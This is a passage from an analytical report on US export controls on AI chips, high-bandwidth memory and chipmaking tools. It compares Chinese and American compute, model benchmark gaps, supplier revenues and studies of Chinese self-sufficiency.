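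The table converts Huawei's output into Nvidia H100 equivalents by memory bandwidth. It assumes 3.35 TB/s per H100 and uses Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips Huawei will make in 2026.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Bandwidth of each | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 358,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 3.2 TB/s | 411,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Up to 4 TB/s | Up to 382,000 |

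Measured by memory bandwidth, the total is equivalent to at most 1.15 million H100s, or about 200,000 of Nvidia's current Rubin chips. Bandwidth is a good measure for generating text but a poor one for training, and comparing arithmetic speed would give a different number.

Individual sites show a similar gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The site can supply its AI servers with up to 286 megawatts. It has roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, which suggests that chip supply limits them more than power does.

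These gaps do not measure the effect of the controls. Britain, Germany and Japan can buy Nvidia's chips freely, and Pilz and colleagues found that they play only marginal roles in AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead to the country's dominance in cloud computing and AI development. American companies also have more money to spend. Z.ai, one of China's leading AI developers, had revenue of just $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government.)

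Still, the controls must account for some of the gap. Chinese buyers have been paying several times the normal price for smuggled HBM, which they would hardly do if they had all the chips they wanted. The controls affect Huawei's own production more directly, by restricting its access to TSMC, foreign memory and the best chipmaking tools.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most comparisons of Chinese and American models are really comparisons of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best Chinese models tend to be open-weight and the best American ones closed, so the gap between Chinese and American models is close to, but not the same as, the gap between open and closed models.

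*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined benchmark index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The measured gap therefore depends partly on how recently a Chinese company has released one.

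Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

CAISI uses a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results according to the formula

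chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This lets CAISI combine easy and hard benchmarks in a single score. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, this gap means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

| Source | Model tested | Basis of comparison | Gap |
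|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
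| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. On a published set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a programming benchmark that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report put V4 about two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on leaked questions, so private tests are the better guide to ability on new work.

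CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, like BIS, so it has some interest in finding that China is behind. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and DeepSeek, which has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, partly agrees. DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

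Opinions about the American lead changed quickly after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3's cyber capabilities well behind those of the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, involving 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. On general benchmarks, Raschka puts K3 95 days behind when its weights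 were released.

The gap shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap in January 2025. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the controls were holding China back more each year, one might expect the gap to widen steadily, but these figures do not show that.

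### Models the public cannot use

Most of these comparisons leave out the strongest American models because laboratories often hold them back from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could break into software without human help, but gave it only to selected organisations that were fixing security flaws. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding fits Barry's estimate.

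If an American laboratory uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a three-month gap between products is a six-month gap between laboratories. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, which shortens the gap again. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights 11 days after customers could first use the model, so dating K3 from the release of its weights makes it look 11 days later than it was. American laboratories probably hold back more, because their strongest models raise more security concerns and their safety tests take time, but outsiders cannot measure the difference.

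### Why a large compute gap can produce a small model gap

A gap of a few months looks surprisingly small beside a compute gap of five to 25 times. Part of the explanation is that AI developers increase their compute so quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. If compute were all that mattered, a country with less of it would trail by

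lag in months = 12 × log (compute ratio) / log 4.1

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Lag if only compute mattered |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese supercomputers, March 2025 | 5 | 14 months |
| US and Chinese shares of compute since 2022 | 7 | 17 months |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's flagship site | 14 | 23 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's production | 25 | 27 months |

Even a 25-fold compute shortage would correspond to a lag of little more than two years. But the measured gaps are mostly three to eight months, which would correspond to a compute ratio of only 1.4 to 2.6, so something other than compute is making up most of the difference.

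A company trains its best model on only part of its compute. It uses the rest for experiments, smaller models and, above all, serving customers. A Chinese developer can give its main training run a larger share and do less of everything else. National compute totals therefore overstate the difference in compute used to train individual American and Chinese models.

Followers also have an easier task, because a developer at the frontier uses much of its compute on experiments that fail, while a company a few months behind can see which ideas worked. The follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. Distillation can keep a follower close to the leader without letting it overtake, because the follower needs a better model to learn from. One would therefore expect distillation to produce a small and fairly stable gap.

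Compute is not enough either. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford, and its Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December 2026. Yet Raschka found Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

Both sides cite the two models that made DeepSeek famous. V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on a composite benchmark in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o. R1, a model trained to reason at length, followed in January 2025 and was then 130 days behind the leading closed models by Raschka's measure.

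DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 for both, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 rules. The chip had slower connections to other chips than the H100 but kept its fast memory and most of its arithmetic speed. BIS closed this gap in the rules in October 2023.

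DeepSeek said that V3's training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. It assumed a rent of $2 an hour, which gives

2,788,000 × $2 = about $5.6 million

This figure covers the final training run but leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek pointed out. It also assumes the chips were rented, whereas a company that owns its cluster has to buy it first. The run used 2,048 chips and would have taken about 57 days. Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, almost a hundred times as many.

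Critics of the controls conclude that a good team can build a nearly leading model with a small number of restricted chips, and that the shortage forced DeepSeek to become efficient. Supporters reply that the H800 was barely restricted, so R1 shows what happens when a rule has a loophole. They also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Liang had an interest in looser controls, and a shortage made his company's results look more impressive, but DeepSeek's engineers had visibly worked hard to get around the constraint he described.

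Both sides have a point, but neither can use DeepSeek's two models to judge the controls on memory and chipmaking tools. DeepSeek trained the models on the H800, which contained foreign HBM and a processor that TSMC made in Taiwan, so a shortage of Chinese memory or SMIC's low yields could not have held them back. DeepSeek also finished V3 within weeks of BIS announcing the HBM ban.

The models show that a country's total compute is a poor predictor of what one company can achieve. Even under strict controls, a country can assemble many clusters of 2,000 chips. If frontier models come to need hundreds of thousands of chips, a country with few good chips will find it much harder to assemble even one cluster that large.

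### Other ways to get compute and know-how

Chinese developers have relied on American technology throughout. According to the newsletter essay *AI* (Parekh, 2026), smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models helped them stay close to the frontier. They could also buy some Nvidia chips legally.

How much these legal chips help depends on which chips the US government controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best controlled Nvidia chips were 23.6 times as fast as the best uncontrolled ones, and that recent policy changes could reduce the ratio to 3.54. A change that large could easily outweigh a year of progress at Huawei.

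Rented chips may matter even more. Foreign cloud services give China access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post report. That is close to Huawei's output for the year, measured by memory bandwidth. The report, published in October, forecast that the figure would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but BIS restricted such rentals a few weeks later.

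Chinese developers have also become more efficient. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards compute-saving methods, such as compressing models and adjusting only a few of their parameters. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers copied more open-source AI projects to work on. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States.

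This is some of the better evidence that the controls changed what Chinese developers do. However, Jin and colleagues describe an association rather than a proven effect, and they do not show that the changes made up for the lost chips. Other news can also affect such counts. For example, BIS tightened its rules in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. American companies can also read Chinese research and apply the same methods to far more chips.

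Funding has also improved. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, so it can now raise much more for chips. A shortage of money has probably held back Chinese developers at times, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the controls.

### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Comparing China before and after October 2022 mixes the effect of the controls with that of the AI boom that began when ChatGPT appeared the next month. Comparing China with another country does not work well either, because no other country has both an AI industry like China's and free access to chips.

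The formula for compute and lag at least gives a sense of scale. Suppose Chinese developers would have had twice as much compute without the controls. Losing half of it would set them back

12 × log 2 / log 4.1 = about 6 months

if they did nothing to compensate. With three times as much compute, the delay would be about nine months. The true delay would be smaller, because distillation and efficiency gains have already made up for much of China's overall shortage. On these assumptions the controls could have cost Chinese developers anything from a few weeks to several months. They could not explain a gap of several years, but no such gap exists.

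The controls may also have affected AI progress in both countries. If the threat of losing access to foreign technology pushed Chinese companies towards open-weight models, as Jin and colleagues suggest, it may have helped them share methods and catch up faster. If the controls reduced what American companies earn in China, they may have slowed the frontier a little. The gap could then be narrow even if the controls also held Chinese companies back, because these effects would partly cancel out.

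According to Parekh, Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to block smuggling, overseas rentals and distillation at once, which makes that month a better test than most earlier dates. If Chinese models fall clearly further behind in 2027, those channels must have mattered. But it will be hard to tell which mattered most, since distillation relies on American models and has little to do with hardware.

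### Why memory and tool controls take longer to act

A ban on finished AI chips can affect a developer as soon as it needs more of them, but a ban on memory works more slowly because Huawei still had old HBM to use in 2026. Huawei also has to package the memory, install the finished chips in a data centre and make them work together before a developer can spend months training a model on them.

Tool controls take even longer to have an effect, because chipmakers keep the machines they already have. The controls limit them when they try to expand, move to a finer process or replace worn parts. Models that Chinese companies released in 2026 may have depended little on Chinese memory or recently bought tools, so their quality is weak evidence of how well either control works.

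The delay would matter less if compute grew slowly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips installed in the latest year make up

1 − 1 / 2.5 = 60%

of all the capacity ever installed. A country that stopped receiving new chips would have only 40% of the capacity it would otherwise have had after one year, and 16% after two. An existing stock of chips therefore protects China for a short time only.

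The effect of the memory and tool controls also depends on the other controls. While Chinese developers can get Nvidia chips, the HBM ban could be very effective against Huawei and still do little to delay their best models. If BIS succeeds in cutting off their access to the overseas data centres, they will depend more on Huawei, and its shortage of HBM will slow them more. If Washington lets Nvidia sell more chips like the H200 in China, the opposite will happen.

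### Training a model and serving it

The memory controls probably affect how widely China can use AI more than how good its best model is. A company trains a model once, however many people use it, but needs more chips to run it as the number of users grows and answers get longer. Generating text is also the task that depends most on memory.

Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Flanders-China. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 GB, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s or 22 of Huawei's 950PRs, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Moonshot paid the large cost of building K3 once, but an operator that wants to serve ten times as many people needs many more such groups of chips, and Huawei's best memory is scarce.

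Prices do not yet show an acute shortage. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 was cheaper on five of them, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. But a company may charge little to win customers, and a low price does not indicate how many it can serve.

Open weights also let Chinese companies spread their models without supplying the chips. A bank in Brazil or a start-up in California can download K3 and run it on its own Nvidia hardware, as CAISI did with V4. A shortage of HBM in China therefore limits foreign use of Chinese models much less than use inside China. This makes the controls less effective at protecting America's share of the world market, but matters less for constraining the Chinese military, which would want to run its models on chips in China.

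Benchmark scores largely miss the effect of having more compute to run models. CAISI gives every model the same budget, such as one million tokens, weighted by type, on its private programming test. A company or an army with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many AI agents or let each one work longer, so two countries with equally good models could get very different amounts of work out of them.

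The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. If so, a shortage of compute for running models would eventually also slow the development of better ones.

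## Costs to suppliers and the push for self-sufficiency

Critics' two main economic objections to the controls are that lost sales leave American and allied suppliers with less money for the research that keeps them ahead, and that the controls push China to replace those suppliers sooner. CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes both arguments and describes the policy as "boomeranging". The controls have clearly cost some suppliers money, but the leading toolmakers' research has not visibly suffered. The evidence on self-sufficiency is more troubling for supporters of the controls.

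### What suppliers lose when BIS restricts a customer

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had restricted. They identified 156 listed suppliers with customers that BIS added to the Entity List or two similar lists between 2010 and 2022. For each supplier, they estimated how its share price normally moved with the stock market and used this to calculate

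abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Over the 20 days after an announcement, suppliers' abnormal returns totaled −2.5% on average. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which implies a company worth about $34 billion. Across 156 suppliers, the loss was about $130 billion, the study's best-known figure.

Crosignani and colleagues compared the suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industries that exported to unrestricted Chinese customers. They followed both groups for three years before and after the restriction. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, relative to the comparison group. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks reduced their term loans to these companies, charged them more interest and lent for shorter periods.

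The suppliers also lost Chinese business that BIS had not restricted. They ended 50 to 75% more relationships with other Chinese customers and started 60 to 68% fewer new ones, probably because they feared that these customers would pass goods on or be restricted next. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries in the following three years.

The restricted Chinese companies adapted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue, especially those in allied countries. Some of the revenue that American suppliers lost therefore went to allied competitors, which is an argument for getting allies to impose the same controls.

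The $130 billion is a poor estimate of what the controls on memory and chipmaking tools cost. It covers many industries and almost entirely predates the country-wide rule of October 2022. It also reflects investors' expectations rather than money the companies had already lost. The study did not measure research spending, which is what the objection is about. It found that employment fell but capital spending did not, so the companies seem to have protected their long-term plans.

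### Research spending has kept rising

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, examines research at the 30 companies that made up a leading American index of chip stocks in September 2024. Schumacher read what their managers had told investors, then compared the companies that said the controls had affected them with the rest over the two years before and after each restriction.

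| Change over two years | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | About +30% | About +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 rule | +68% | +27% |

Schumacher found no case in which managers reported that the controls had reduced innovation. He could not yet count patents for the later period, because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months.

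The 68% does not mean that the controls helped. The October 2022 rule covered products for AI data centres, so the companies it affected were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Schumacher gives this as one explanation, along with government subsidies, high profits and continued business from innovative customers such as TSMC. The sample also comes from a list of leading companies drawn up in 2024, which leaves out any that had shrunk or failed by then. The study makes a visible decline in research very unlikely, but the affected companies might have spent more if they had kept all their Chinese sales.

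Until recently, the toolmakers did not lose Chinese revenue overall. Gregory Allen of CSIS found that the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML and the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Advantest also did better in China than in the rest of the world. Much of this demand was stockpiling. In July 2024, ASML's chief executive said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" the equipment they had bought, and a Lam Research executive described similar behaviour a month later. Stockpiling brought forward sales that the companies would otherwise have made later, so their revenue in the years afterwards is a better measure of what the controls cost them.

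That test has begun, and the companies are doing well. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 47% in the third quarter of 2024 to 42% a year later, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025). ASML (2025) then warned that its Chinese sales would decline significantly in 2026, but did not expect its total sales to fall. ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) show second-quarter sales of €9.3 billion. Research spending was €1.3 billion, slightly more than the €1.2 billion ASML had planned for the last quarter of 2025.

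Applied Materials' revenue rose by 24.8% to $9.12 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, while China's share fell from 35% to 28%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026). Its Chinese revenue was therefore

a year earlier: 0.35 × 9.12 / 1.248 = about $2.6 billion

in 2026: 0.28 × 9.12 = about $2.6 billion

Nearly all the growth came from other countries. Applied Materials' revenue in the next quarter was 53% higher than a year earlier. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributes this increase to demand for AI. According to Kwon's *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026), the company has also opened a joint research centre in Silicon Valley and has 15 partnerships there, including one with Intel.

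Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts its sales from worldwide demand for wafers, whichever country they are made in. On that reasoning, lost Chinese sales may matter less than they seem to, because if a Chinese plant cannot buy machines for advanced chips, a plant in Taiwan or South Korea can buy them and make the chips instead. The argument is strongest for advanced tools, which have few other suppliers. For older tools, foreign toolmakers may permanently lose orders to Chinese competitors. The AI boom has also made other buyers unusually easy to find, and losing Chinese customers would hurt more in a slump.

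*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, models a much more drastic case, in which the United States and China suddenly stop trading chips altogether. American companies could lose $77 billion in sales in the first year, which Long uses to argue for keeping controls to a minimum. But in the model, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain $62 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion, so most of the loss would help allies rather than China. Allied controls could prevent some of the loss.

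The clearest harm so far is to American factory work. Allen divided the three American toolmakers' sales in China by the value of all chipmaking equipment that China imported from the United States. The ratio rose from 1.1 in 2016, when almost everything the companies sold came from American factories, to 3.1 in 2024. The companies were expanding in Singapore and Malaysia, partly because some early controls applied only to goods shipped from the United States, a gap that BIS narrowed in December 2024. More recently, some Chinese customers have demanded that toolmakers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

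### Could the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls overcome Chinese chipmakers' reluctance to use unproven local machines, in three steps:

1. The chipmaker loses access to the foreign machine, or fears that it will, and orders from a Chinese toolmaker instead. The toolmaker now has a guaranteed market at home.
2. The government pays for much of the development. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion chip fund, its third in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*.
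3. Engineers from both companies work together in the plant, find out why wafers fail and use what they learn to improve the next machine. Other plants then have more reason to buy it.

Fear of a ban can be enough to start a push for self-sufficiency. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to the flash-memory maker YMTC, more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers were working full-time to replace American technology. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access to frontier technology in the short term but have made its push for autonomy more unified and urgent.

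Defenders such as FDD (2025), a think tank that favours strong controls, reply that China had set out to replace its foreign suppliers before the controls began. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chips. The Made in China 2025 roadmap set targets for Chinese companies to supply half the equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm chips by 2025.

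Allen adds that China came to dominate the production of solar cells and solar manufacturing equipment without American controls to provoke it. Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips. In September 2024 the research firm Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for designing and making chips but perhaps miss those for equipment. Allen concludes that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls does.

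Besides orders, Chinese toolmakers need precise components and experienced engineers to achieve good yields, and the controls restrict access to both. Before October 2022, they could generally buy American components and hire American experts. Foreign companies also trained staff at Chinese plants to use their machines and sometimes helped develop advanced production processes. The controls removed this help along with the foreign competition.

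Allen's reply is convincing against the claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, but less so against the claim that they sped it up. He accepts that the controls made China's government and companies want local tools more, and argues only that wanting them is not enough. He also notes that growth in research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers was very fast before the controls and slowed somewhat after 2021. But Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, and the government's quota for domestic equipment came too late to explain much of that increase. The controls probably explain some of it, at least in etching and deposition, where Chinese machines were already usable.

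### Evidence from Chinese companies

Several economists have tried to measure how Chinese companies responded to earlier US restrictions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied the 2007 rule on goods for military users in China. Using data from 2000 to 2013, they compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only goods BIS had dropped from its draft list.

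The affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. The drop was surprisingly large for a rule aimed only at military users, and Liu and colleagues suggest that many American exporters avoided sales that might carry legal risk. Imports from other countries replaced only part of the loss. The companies' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison group. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, related patents rose by 361%, though from a tiny base of about one patent a year for every 50 companies.

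This is the critics' best evidence, but it has weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely on size, growth and past research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. BIS had also dropped goods partly because they mattered less to the military, so the goods it kept were probably more strategic. China's 2006 plan began to support strategic technologies at about the same time, so some of the affected companies might have done more research anyway.

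Studies of the Entity List are less encouraging for China. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, compared companies that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. After a listing, patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when weighted by citations from later patents. The decline came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Losing contact with foreign experts apparently hurt these companies more than the pressure to innovate helped them.

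Using company accounts from 2012 to 2024, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that a listing reduced revenue by about 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, compared with similar unlisted companies. It did not significantly affect solvency, so the companies shrank but on average did not go out of business. However, only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies had enough data to include. They also could not see whether companies had moved business to new, unlisted affiliates, so some of the lost revenue may have moved rather than disappeared. They cite four other studies that found more innovation after a listing, contrary to the World Bank result.

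The studies may disagree partly because they measure different companies. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, found that listed companies and the sectors that use their technology became less profitable and less innovative. Upstream companies, in the sectors whose technology the listed companies use, became more productive and did more original research. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in upstream patents, and Liu and colleagues found their largest percentage increase among suppliers. If the same holds for chips, restricting SMIC would hurt it but help Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC.

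The pattern fits the growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales, but it may not fully apply to the newer controls. The 2007 rule and most Entity List decisions left upstream companies free to buy foreign components, but BIS has restricted components for Chinese toolmakers since 2022. None of these studies isolates the effect of those restrictions.

Patents are also a weak measure of self-sufficiency. Han and colleagues found that Chinese companies in sectors more cut off from American technology filed more patents but had lower profits and productivity, which they call "reinventing the wheel". A toolmaker can patent many ways around a foreign design without building a machine that runs reliably. The restrictions may also have left Chinese engineers with less foreign technology to learn from. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent filings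 in China fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields, compared with other fields.

### The Soviet comparison

Supporters of controls sometimes cite the Soviet Union, which never caught up with the West in computing. CoCom was controlling transistor exports by the mid-1950s, according to Schumacher. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to base their main line of computers on IBM's System/360. Soviet agencies obtained Western designs, chips and machines through spies and front companies, but Soviet factories struggled to mass-produce reliable chips. By the time they could copy a product, Western companies had usually moved on to a better one.

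Historians usually blame the Soviet lag in computing on central planning and the decision to copy Western designs, as well as on the Western embargo. Factories had to meet production quotas and had little reason to please customers, and the country had no large consumer market to pay for better chips. This makes it hard to say how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without CoCom.

The Soviet comparison holds best for lithography. A Chinese team that takes apart an old ASML machine faces much the same problem as Soviet engineers did, because copying it takes years and ASML keeps improving its newer machines. The comparison fails for most of the rest of the industry. Chinese chipmakers compete for customers, sell phones and memory in huge numbers, and employ many engineers with foreign experience. They can also still buy a lot of foreign equipment, which CoCom would never have allowed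 the Soviet Union to do.

### Selling to preserve dependence or denying to buy time

If the United States and its allies keep selling China a machine, they earn money and China stays dependent on them longer. If they stop, China has to do without the machine until it can make its own, which it may manage sooner than if sales had continued. The choice depends largely on how long China would take to develop a substitute in each case.

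Suppose China could replace one type of machine in three years if sales stopped and five if they continued, and a harder type in 12 years if sales stopped and 18 if they continued. Someone who thinks the next five years will decide the competition in AI would see little benefit in denying China the easier machine, because China would have its own for the last two of those years. Denying China the harder machine would leave it without one for all five years. Someone more concerned about who sells chipmaking tools in 2040 might prefer to sell both.

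Those who favour selling must assume that foreign sales slow Chinese toolmakers and that China will keep buying. The second assumption looks doubtful now that Chinese plants have to buy half their new equipment at home. If the aim is to preserve leverage, they must also assume that Washington would one day use it, since otherwise the sales bring in revenue without restraining China, and that it could do so before Chinese companies stockpiled what they needed.

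Those who favour denying China a machine must assume that China cannot replace it quickly even under pressure, that allied companies will not supply it, and that a few years' delay is worth the lost sales. Allen argues that the United States has already incurred most of the costs, because fear of further controls will drive China to replace foreign tools whatever Washington does now. Half measures, he says, bring nearly all the costs of strict controls but few of the benefits. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* agrees that there is "no way back" to the old chip industry, but warns that lost market share could eventually weaken American companies.

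Allen's argument is probably overstated. Fear of a ban makes a Chinese chipmaker want an alternative, but an actual ban also gives its Chinese supplier the orders and test wafers needed to improve. This effect is strongest where Chinese machines are nearly good enough, as in much of etching and deposition, and weakest for EUV, where no Chinese supplier has anything to sell. High-bandwidth memory is somewhere in between. If CXMT expands as fast as SemiAnalysis expects, the memory ban will have delayed China by only a few years, so its value depends heavily on how much AI developers can do in that time.
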